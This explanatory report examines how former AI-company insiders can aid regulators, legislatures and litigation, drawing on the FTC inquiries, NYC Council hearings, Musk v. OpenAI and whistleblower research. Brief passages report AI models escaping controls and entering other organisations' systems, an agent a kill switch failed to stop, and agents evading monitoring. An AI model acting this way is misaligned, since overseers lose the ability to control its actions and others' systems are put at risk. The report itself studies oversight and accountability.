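Unlike evaluators, some regulators can demand a developer's records without its consent, but they often don't know which records to demand. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. A former insider could have helped the agency narrow that order to particular tests and model versions.

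### What an agency can use

A useful report starts with a law that the agency enforces. The FTC acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, so a report to it needs to show that a company misled consumers or exposed them to substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53. OpenAI's whistleblowers based their 2024 complaint to the SEC on the agency's rule against contracts that discourage people from contacting it. None of these agencies can bring a case based only on an accusation that a company is reckless.

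The report should also identify a record by its exact name. The FTC obtains documents with a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The demand must by law describe each class of documents clearly enough for the company to identify them, and the company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw it. An exact name from a former insider helps the FTC meet that requirement and makes the demand harder to challenge.

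Agency lawyers also need a technical explanation they can follow. One page is often enough to cover what the test measures, what a normal result looks like, and what innocent reasons the company might give for a bad one.

Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers, and a former evaluator remembers that the chatbot did badly on a self-harm test shortly before release. The evaluator could help the agency make its request more specific in three steps.

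| What the agency knows | What it can ask for |
|---|---|
| Only the advertisement | A description of how the company tests for risks to minors |
| The release date and the subject of the test | All self-harm test results for the model released on May 12 |
| The test's internal name and the versions tested | Every run of "teen-distress" on the last two versions before release, including repeated runs |
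| Who approved the launch and where they discussed it | The signed approval, and messages from that week asking for a delay |

The last request matters because a bad score doesn't show that anyone responsible for the launch knew about it. The agency should include a broader request alongside the precise ones, in case the former evaluator misremembered a name.

The former evaluator may worry that even naming the test would breach a contract. Their lawyer can suggest that the agency order them to testify, since a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse anyone from obeying a lawful subpoena.

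### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones wrote to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, in March 2024, while still working as an engineer at Microsoft. He had tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time, and anyone could try to reproduce his findings. He said that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe for everyone, including children, while people inside the company knew that it produced harmful images. As evidence he cited the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any Device." and the app's all-ages rating in Google's store.

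This was close to what the FTC needs, because Jones contrasted a public claim with something the company allegedly knew. CNBC's reporters could also check his prompts, and they found that "pro-choice" produced demons and monsters threatening infants and that "car accident" could produce sexualised women beside wrecked cars.

Microsoft blocked "pro-choice" and several other prompts within days of CNBC's report, although "car accident" still returned violent scenes. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but has not announced any action in response. Press coverage probably led to these blocks, which were mostly limited to the examples that Jones and CNBC had publicised.

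The images showed what the tool could produce but not what Microsoft knew. Jones's dated reports to the company, which began in December 2023, would show that it knew of problems by then. To find out whether anyone knew before release, the FTC would have needed the pre-launch test results.

### The Senate hearing in September 2024

William Saunders and Helen Toner testified on September 17, 2024 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, also testified.

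Saunders said that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Investigators could have checked this claim against access logs, security audits and repair dates, but no senator is known to have subpoenaed those records.

Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI's new o1 model was the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk. He had left the company seven months before the model's release, and OpenAI had published the finding in o1's system card five days before the hearing. His training helped him explain why the finding mattered, but this part of his testimony contained no inside information.

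Toner spoke more about policy. She said many people inside the leading companies took the prospect of human-level AI far more seriously than the public did. She asked Congress for transparency requirements, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

The hearing's influence is hard to measure. Grassley's whistleblower bill followed in May 2025 and matched one of Toner's recommendations, but the Right to Warn letter and the complaint about OpenAI's contracts had already made the case for it. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal evaluation. They had proposed licensing such models a year before Saunders and Toner testified, so the hearing may have strengthened their position without changing it.

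### OpenAI's restructuring

Former OpenAI staff had a stronger legal basis for appealing to regulators in 2025, when the company planned to remove its business from the control of the nonprofit that founded it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charitable assets in their states and could challenge the plan in court.

In April 2025 about ten former employees signed the open letter *Not For Private Gain* with three Nobel laureates and other experts. They asked the attorneys general to demand answers about the plan and stop it. They listed safeguards that OpenAI had built into its structure and argued that the company had no right to trade them away. Most of their evidence came from public documents, including OpenAI's charter, but former employees could say how seriously people at the company had taken those promises.

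OpenAI announced on May 5 that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In October the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead with conditions. The revised restructuring met some of the letter's demands.

| Safeguard the letter defended | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the business | Kept: the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
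| The mission comes before profit | Partly kept: directors may consider only the mission on safety and security matters |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Lost: the nonprofit received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if its value rises enough |
| Most directors are independent and hold no equity | Partly met: within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board |
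| The nonprofit owns any artificial general intelligence | Not among the published conditions |

The attorneys general also required OpenAI to keep its safety and security committee under the nonprofit, with the power to halt a model's release. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't sit on the board. The requirement gave later insiders a named body with the authority to act on a warning.

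The former employees deserve some of the credit, but it is impossible to say how much. Delaware's attorney general was already reviewing the plan in 2024, and Elon Musk, Meta and a large coalition of Californian charities also opposed it. Deaths linked to ChatGPT, including a young Californian's suicide, gave the attorneys general another reason to press OpenAI about safety, and they wrote to the company about the deaths in September 2025.

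The signatories had to show that a charity was about to give up protections it had promised the public, not that any model was dangerous. The attorneys general could read most of those promises for themselves.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

Jacob Coxon announced on X on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had done research there and at OpenAI for three years, and KSL called him relatively junior. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". AP reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

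Coxon also wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a factual claim about what they believe, and Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher at Anthropic, quickly supported him. But reports of Hubinger's estimate conflict. KSL says he put the chance of extinction within a decade below 10%, while the Center for AI Safety's newsletter says he put it above 10%. A legislator quoting the figure would need to check Hubinger's post.

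Others in the industry had already expressed this belief. KSL notes that nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed a letter in July urging the US government to regulate AI and slow its development. Altman also said in July that companies might have to pace AI development. So although KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI endorsed a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation, Coxon can't have changed all of their minds.

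ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to promote their own safety work before selling shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, another former insider, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction was distracting from present dangers such as the military use of AI. Legislators who heard only from Coxon would have come away with different priorities from hers.

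Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont replied to Coxon that he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Reports give different dates for the bill's introduction. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives September 3, five days before Coxon's post. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on September 23, with endorsements from several current AI company employees.

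Sanders's office justified the bill mainly with incidents that AI companies had disclosed themselves, rather than with Coxon's resignation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reported that their models had escaped controls or entered other organisations' systems. The employees who endorsed the bill mostly contributed opinions about what might happen next.

Coxon testified before the New York City Council on October 5 at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely. Coxon said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack, which was already public. He could speak with authority about attitudes inside two companies, but the press accounts of his testimony contain no new incident,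 document or test result.

His presence did help bring companies before the Council. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned of subpoenas, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The hearing lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

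Some of the officials' questions were easy to answer without revealing much. Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know, and that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate, asked which guardrail the companies would resist hardest, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026). The question was shrewd, but an executive could answer it by naming a guardrail that nobody was proposing.

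Questions about OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers had a similar problem. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer said she had not taken part in the decision and didn't know whether the researchers were dismissed for sharing information. The Council could have asked OpenAI beforehand for the written findings of its investigation and for a witness who had read them. The dismissed researchers could have told the Council which messages and policies to request.

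Menin may get more useful material in private. She invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). New York's whistleblower law permits reports to an elected local body, so people it covers could tell the Council about a specific danger.

The bills were already before the Council when Coxon testified, and none is known to cite him. One would protect employees and some contractors who report a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety. Another would require outside validation and a human-operated off switch for certain AI systems sold or used in the city. Coxon said such switches might help in the short term but were unlikely to be enough.

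Tomkowitz (2026) set out the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections later that month in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. He argued that the bills used overly broad definitions, would hold companies to standards nobody had yet written, and would increase the risk of litigation by rewarding whistleblowers. His point about standards is fair, and it also affects whistleblowers, because an employee can't show that a company broke a standard that hasn't been written.

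Former insiders may soon have a more powerful audience in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic majority has signalled that it will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members have also formed an AI safety caucus that plans to investigate incidents with help from industry contacts. The caucus can't issue subpoenas, but it could pass a precise question to a committee with that power.

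### The FTC's 2026 subpoenas

The FTC's investigation of AI companies began before Coxon resigned. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a person with knowledge of the inquiry said its first steps came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. The agency confirmed the investigation on September 30.

In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* says the demands are 50 pages long and cover security failures, safeguards, privacy and promotional materials. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* relays an Axios report that the agency also planned to subpoena third parties.

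About two weeks later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. It had not confirmed whether OpenAI's leaders were among them, according to *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* (UA.News). When *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported on the investigation at the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, and it has announced none since.

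No former employee is publicly known to have contributed to the investigation, but one may have. The FTC keeps its investigations confidential, and a careful whistleblower would want it to. The agency didn't need a former employee's help to open the investigation, because the companies had disclosed many of the incidents themselves.

A former insider could still help FTC lawyers decide which documents to read first, since a 50-page demand may bring in millions. The request for promotional materials suggests that the lawyers want to compare what the companies advertised with what staff knew. Someone who helped write a safety statement could tell them who supplied the evidence for it and whether anyone objected to the wording.

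### What whistleblowers add in other industries

Researchers have measured what insiders contribute to enforcement mainly by studying corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who brought to light 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%.

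Money seems to have encouraged employees to speak up. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where those who expose fraud against the government can claim part of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs in other ways, such as how closely billing records document a fraud, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed after speaking up.

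In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Call, Martin and colleagues matched government records of employees' complaints with US enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012 to study what happens once an agency takes up a case. Whistleblower involvement was associated with about $93 million more in penalties for the company, $56 million more for the employees held responsible, and 27 more months in prison for executives. Regulators also began proceedings sooner in these cases.

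These are associations, and employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have brought heavier penalties anyway. The researchers adjusted for observable differences between cases, but they couldn't assign whistleblowers at random. Dyck and colleagues could also count only detected frauds, so any schemes that employees are unusually bad at exposing would be missing from the data.

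The findings probably carry over to AI in that employees often know about misconduct before anyone else. The size of the effect may not, because accounting fraud is a well-defined offence that leaves financial records, while many alarming decisions at AI developers break no law. SB 53 also caps the penalty for a single breach at $1 million, so even an excellent witness couldn't add $93 million to it.

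The New York City proposals show how small a reward could be. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* reports that a person whose complaint led the city to recover money could receive 25% of it, and that selling an AI system without the required validation or off switch would cost up to $25,000 per instance. One violation would earn the person at most $6,250. Kokotajlo risked OpenAI equity worth at least $1.7 million, which would take about 270 rewards of that size to replace. Rewards this small might encourage a contractor or a customer but would hardly influence a senior researcher.

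### Hiring people from the labs

Governments can also get inside expertise by hiring people who have worked at AI developers. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hired Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. He had run a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models.

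Unlike a witness, a former lab researcher on the staff can question an evaluation plan before the company runs it, notice over several months that a developer has quietly changed how it reports a score, and teach colleagues who have never trained a large model. But they may recognise that an answer is incomplete and not be free to explain why, because of their old confidentiality agreement.

Their independence is harder to guarantee. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that some staff at the US institute's parent agency opposed Christiano's appointment, fearing that his links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with extreme risks, would compromise its objectivity. He had also founded the organisation from which METR later emerged, so he had ties to evaluators as well as to a developer. Officials can also leave government for developers, as Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director,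 did when she joined Anthropic in 2025. Nothing suggests that she favoured the company while in office, but officials who hope for a job at a developer have a reason not to antagonise it.

US law forbids federal employees from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests. Ethics rules generally bar them for a year from specific matters involving a former employer, unless the agency authorises an exception. Shares in a private developer are a particular problem because a new official may be unable to sell them until the next tender offer.

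These rules remove some bias, but they also prevent an agency from assigning new staff to the companies they know best. By the time a former OpenAI researcher can work on an OpenAI case, the company may have replaced the systems they remember. They may also be biased in a competitor's case if they still hold OpenAI shares, since a finding against the competitor could make those shares more valuable. An agency can have them design tests that apply to every developer and leave decisions about individual companies to colleagues. To learn what happened inside OpenAI, it would still need a witness, or a document that a witness had told it to request.

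## Using former employees in court

Private litigants can get many of the same records that a regulator can, but usually only after a judge has refused to dismiss their case. A former employee can help before and after that point, and what they may disclose depends on the role they play.

| Role | What the court can use | What still binds the former employee |
|---|---|---|
| Source for the complaint | Allegations, which the plaintiff must prove later | Confidentiality agreement, trade secret law, privilege |
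| Friend of the court | Legal arguments and perspective, rarely new facts | The same |
| Fact witness | What the person saw, heard or did | Privilege and any protective order |
| Paid expert | Opinions based on reliable methods | Privilege, old confidentiality terms, any protective order |
| Document holder | Records that someone can authenticate and that satisfy the hearsay rules | Privilege, any protective order, a duty not to destroy evidence |

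Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with the company's lawyers about legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, so a former employee can't waive it, even under subpoena. A protective order is a judge's order limiting who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it.

A former employee can also be the plaintiff. In Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), Devin Kim accuses the two companies of retaliation under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, among other claims. If such a case reaches discovery, the plaintiff can demand the company's records about the dismissal and about how managers responded to any warnings.

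### Sources for a complaint

In most American courts, a plaintiff's lawyer may interview a former employee without telling the company, provided the lawyer doesn't ask for privileged information. The interview can supply the specific allegations that a complaint needs, although it isn't evidence. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

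The former employee's confidentiality agreement still applies at this stage, because nobody has ordered them to speak. Federal trade secret immunity may not protect them if the company sues for breach of contract. A former employee usually takes less risk by telling the lawyer which team kept a record than by describing its contents.

Some plaintiffs sue without an inside source. In the Florida Attorney General's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI, the state claims personal knowledge only of the company's public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the allegations but can't vouch for them first-hand.

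### The brief the judge refused

Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024 for allegedly breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus ("friend of the court") brief. Amici are outsiders to a case who normally offer the judge a legal argument or perspective that the parties haven't. The twelve included Rosie Campbell, Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, according to NBC San Diego.

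Former OpenAI employees opposed the company's request to dismiss Musk's lawsuit, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025). They argued that removing the nonprofit's controlling role would betray employees and donors who had relied on OpenAI's commitments. Much of their brief described meetings, memos and promises from their time at the company.

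Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the former employees' brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve. This was predictable, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case doesn't weigh new facts, and OpenAI couldn't cross-examine a brief. She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, when Musk wanted a temporary order to stop OpenAI's conversion. Encode wrote mainly about the public interest, which is relevant to such an order.

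The twelve had also submitted a declaration, three pages long according to Fortune, in which Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to employees. Attaching it to a rejected brief did not put it before a jury. Musk's lawyers could still call any of the twelve as a witness, however, and a year later they called Campbell.

### What a subpoena can reach

A subpoena orders someone to testify or hand over documents. In a federal civil case, the lawyers can issue one themselves, and the recipient can ask a judge to narrow or cancel it. A subpoena generally overrides a confidentiality agreement, so it can compel a former employee to disclose facts they couldn't safely volunteer. Many agreements require the person to notify the company before complying, which gives it time to object. The former employee should answer only what they are asked, since a subpoena about one product launch doesn't permit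 them to discuss everything else they know.

Lawyers usually get documents from the company rather than from people who have left. They ask it to search the files of particular employees, known as custodians, and former insiders can tell them whose files matter. In one dispute over custodians, described in an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the plaintiffs wanted the files of an employee named Mayer, who had managed a team called "Microsoft". They accepted that other people had dealt with Microsoft, but argued that nobody else was likely to have such a broad set of documents.

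Discovery can reach very private records. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give parts of Brockman's journal and 88 million logs of its models' output to newspapers and authors suing it for copyright infringement (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Brockman's diaries also became evidence in Musk's case, along with hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes.

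But a protective order can keep such material from the public. The plaintiff can typically use it only for the lawsuit, and sometimes only outside lawyers and approved experts may read it. The former employee who told the lawyers where to look may never see what they found. Public copies of court papers may also be redacted. In a letter in the newspapers' case, OpenAI denied deliberately deleting user data because of the litigation, but its explanation of what had happened is redacted in the public copy.

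Companies find it harder to keep evidence secret as a case approaches judgment. In federal courts in California, a party generally needs "compelling reasons" to seal documents attached to a motion that could decide the case, and trial exhibits normally become public. If the case settles before either stage, the public may learn almost nothing. An advocacy group that wants to expose a practice should therefore decide early whether it would accept a confidential settlement.

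### Suchir Balaji's documents

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped organise the data it used to train GPT-4. He left in August 2024, and that October he told the New York Times that he believed OpenAI's use of copyrighted material broke the law. He also published an essay explaining why. In it he applied the four-part test for fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and argued that none of the four parts seemed to favour ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that fair use protected its training on publicly available data.

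The essay drew mainly on public evidence, such as research suggesting that traffic to the programming site Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT's release. Anyone could check that, and a court wouldn't defer to a computer scientist's view of copyright law. His first-hand knowledge of how OpenAI assembled its data was potentially much more useful to the newspapers.

On November 18, 2024, lawyers for the Times named Balaji in a court letter as someone who had "unique and relevant documents". Being named didn't mean that he had agreed to testify. The Associated Press reported that he was one of at least 12 people the newspaper had named, many of them current or former OpenAI employees. TechCrunch reported that in a filing a week later, OpenAI agreed to search the files it held for him for material on the copyright concerns he had raised.

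Police found Balaji dead in his San Francisco apartment on November 26. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. He could no longer explain his documents to a jury, but the newspapers could still seek the copies that OpenAI held.

Federal hearsay rules generally treat a statement an employee makes about their work while employed as the employer's own statement. An email that Balaji wrote about training data in 2023 could therefore be evidence against OpenAI. His essay wouldn't qualify under that rule because he wrote it after leaving. Lawyers who interview a former employee should ask what they wrote while employed there, since an old message to a manager may be easier to use than a more detailed account published later.

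### The witnesses in Musk's trial

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", although a federal court might hold one someday. Former employees could still testify about safety where it was relevant to Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

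Campbell gave direct evidence of how the company had changed. Piedmont Exedra reports that she described a shift from research towards commercial products, and said the directors who joined after Altman's reinstatement lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. She had worked there during the shift, and anyone could check her claim about the directors against their careers. She also testified about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

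OpenAI argued in its defence that it had not changed its mission, and the cross-examination of Campbell focused on the cost of pursuing it. She acknowledged that commercial AI products needed a lot of computing power, which OpenAI got through deals with Microsoft, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her concession helped OpenAI explain why it wanted a wealthy partner, but it did not resolve whether OpenAI had neglected safety.

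Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, gave the most specific evidence about a safety procedure. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether she thought he was telling the truth.

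Murati could testify to what Altman said because she heard it, and the hearsay rules let a plaintiff use a chief executive's statements against his company. Her answer is weaker evidence of what the lawyers had decided. Someone in the legal department would know, but OpenAI could try to block the question by claiming privilege. Murati also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared OpenAI would fall apart (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Her support for him then makes her criticism more credible, although she now runs a competing AI company.

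Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner to attack Altman's credibility when they cross-examined him. The former insiders thus helped Musk more in challenging Altman's credibility than in showing that any model was dangerous.

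### Paid experts

A party generally may not pay a witness who testifies about facts more than their expenses and reasonable compensation for their time. It can pay an expert for an opinion, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A former employee could serve as an expert on how AI companies test models, but would have to avoid using their old employer's secrets. Opposing lawyers would also question them about any grudge against the company.

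Musk's side hired outside experts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, charged $5,000 an hour, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, charged $1,500 an hour and estimated he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far.

Russell described a tension between safety and the race to build artificial general intelligence. But after OpenAI objected, the judge kept him from testifying about his broader concerns about existential threats, according to *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (Schizer was also an expert witness for Musk). eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* points out that Musk needed evidence that OpenAI had acted unlawfully, and a warning about the industry's incentives didn't provide it.

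Schizer's evidence was closer to the legal dispute, but he relied on other people for the facts. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. If the jury didn't believe the assumption, his opinion would carry no weight. A challenger who can afford an expert at these rates still needs a former employee or a document to establish what happened.

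### A verdict about the filing deadline

On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They found that any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates, which were August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims.

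The safety episodes that Campbell and Murati described mostly happened later, so their testimony didn't help with this problem. The jury didn't rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so nobody decided whether OpenAI had neglected safety or whether Altman had misled Murati.

Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that his appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit expired was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

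If Campbell were unavailable to testify in a later lawsuit against OpenAI, the plaintiffs might still be able to use the transcript of her earlier testimony, because OpenAI has already had an opportunity to cross-examine her. They would have to show that the company had a similar motive to challenge her testimony the first time.

### The suit to freeze frontier AI

In November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the nonprofits want a court order banning the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their current best. The nonprofits allege that the companies can't control their models and are breaking California's unfair competition law.

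The nonprofits built much of the case on public statements. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), based partly on the complaint, describes quotations from published articles, including a 2015 remark by Altman that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. According to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026), the plaintiffs also cite public statements by current and former employees, including David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety reports. Press accounts mention no unpublished evidence from a former insider.

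Relying on the executives makes legal sense because a plaintiff can generally use a chief executive's statements against the company, while Robinson would probably have to testify before a court could accept his criticisms as true. But Altman's remark is more than a decade old and is little evidence of whether OpenAI can control its 2026 models. Robinson's claim that a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent is more relevant, and the plaintiffs could ask for the logs if the case reaches discovery.

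To sue under this California law, private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Bot Mutiny found no response from the defendants and no ruling as of November 13.

The Florida case suggests that litigation can pressure a developer before any former insider testifies. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The judge hadn't ruled, and OpenAI's own researchers had also raised concerns, so the lawsuit may have been only one reason for the pause.

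### Safety statements to investors

AI developers that sell shares to the public have to describe their risks in stock market filings, and investors can sue over errors in those filings. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue a company over an important false statement in the registration statement for their shares, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, also covers private share sales, but investors must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

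Former employees are especially important in fraud cases. A 1995 law requires investors to plead specific facts that create a "strong inference" of intent, and usually denies them discovery until the judge decides whether to dismiss the case. Their lawyers therefore interview former employees and cite them in the complaint as unnamed witnesses, such as "Confidential Witness 1".

The federal appeals court for California requires enough detail about each witness to show that they would have known what they describe. "A safety engineer who attended launch reviews from January to June 2026" might meet that standard, while "a former employee familiar with safety" probably wouldn't, but colleagues could probably guess who the engineer was. The company may also learn the witness's name in discovery, so lawyers shouldn't promise permanent anonymity.

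A case against Boeing shows what can go wrong. Investors based their complaint on a confidential source who supposedly knew about failed tests of the 787 airliner. The source later denied much of what the complaint attributed to him, and he turned out to have worked for a contractor. None of the investors' lawyers had spoken to him before filing. The judge dismissed the case and later penalised their firm.

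The safety statement also has to be specific. Courts usually treat "safety is our priority" as too vague for an investor to rely on. A stronger case would involve a company that warned its agents "could" evade monitoring when staff had already seen them do it. In 2021 the same appeals court revived part of a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, over filings that omitted a privacy flaw the company had already discovered. A former member of a monitoring team could help in a similar case by dating the first incident and naming the managers who received the report.

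Anthropic wrote in a November 10 filing that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Such a warning may protect a company against investors, who would have difficulty claiming that it hid a danger it had plainly described. But the nonprofits quoted the filing in their lawsuit two days later.

### Rivals and trade secret suits

Musk's own interests made his case harder to believe. On cross-examination he agreed that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk," including at his own company, xAI (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). He also failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

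The same association can hurt a witness's credibility. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without telling it. She now works for Musk's Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so a juror might want to see the board's emails before believing her. A former employee without such ties can protect their credibility by waiting for a subpoena and refusing to help the rival with publicity.

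Companies also sue each other and the people who move between them. OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, accusing him of harassment and a "sham bid" for its assets (Star Tribune's *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk in legal dispute over ChatGPT maker's business ambitions* (2025)). Later that year, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that he copied secrets onto his own devices on the day he sold some of its shares and resigned three days later (Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*).

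xAI brought a separate trade secret case against OpenAI, which a judge dismissed in June 2026. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from its former employees. xAI has appealed. These disputes are about competition, but the reasoning is relevant to an advocacy group that talks to former insiders. The group should tell them in writing not to bring documents or reveal trade secrets, and keep a copy of the message.

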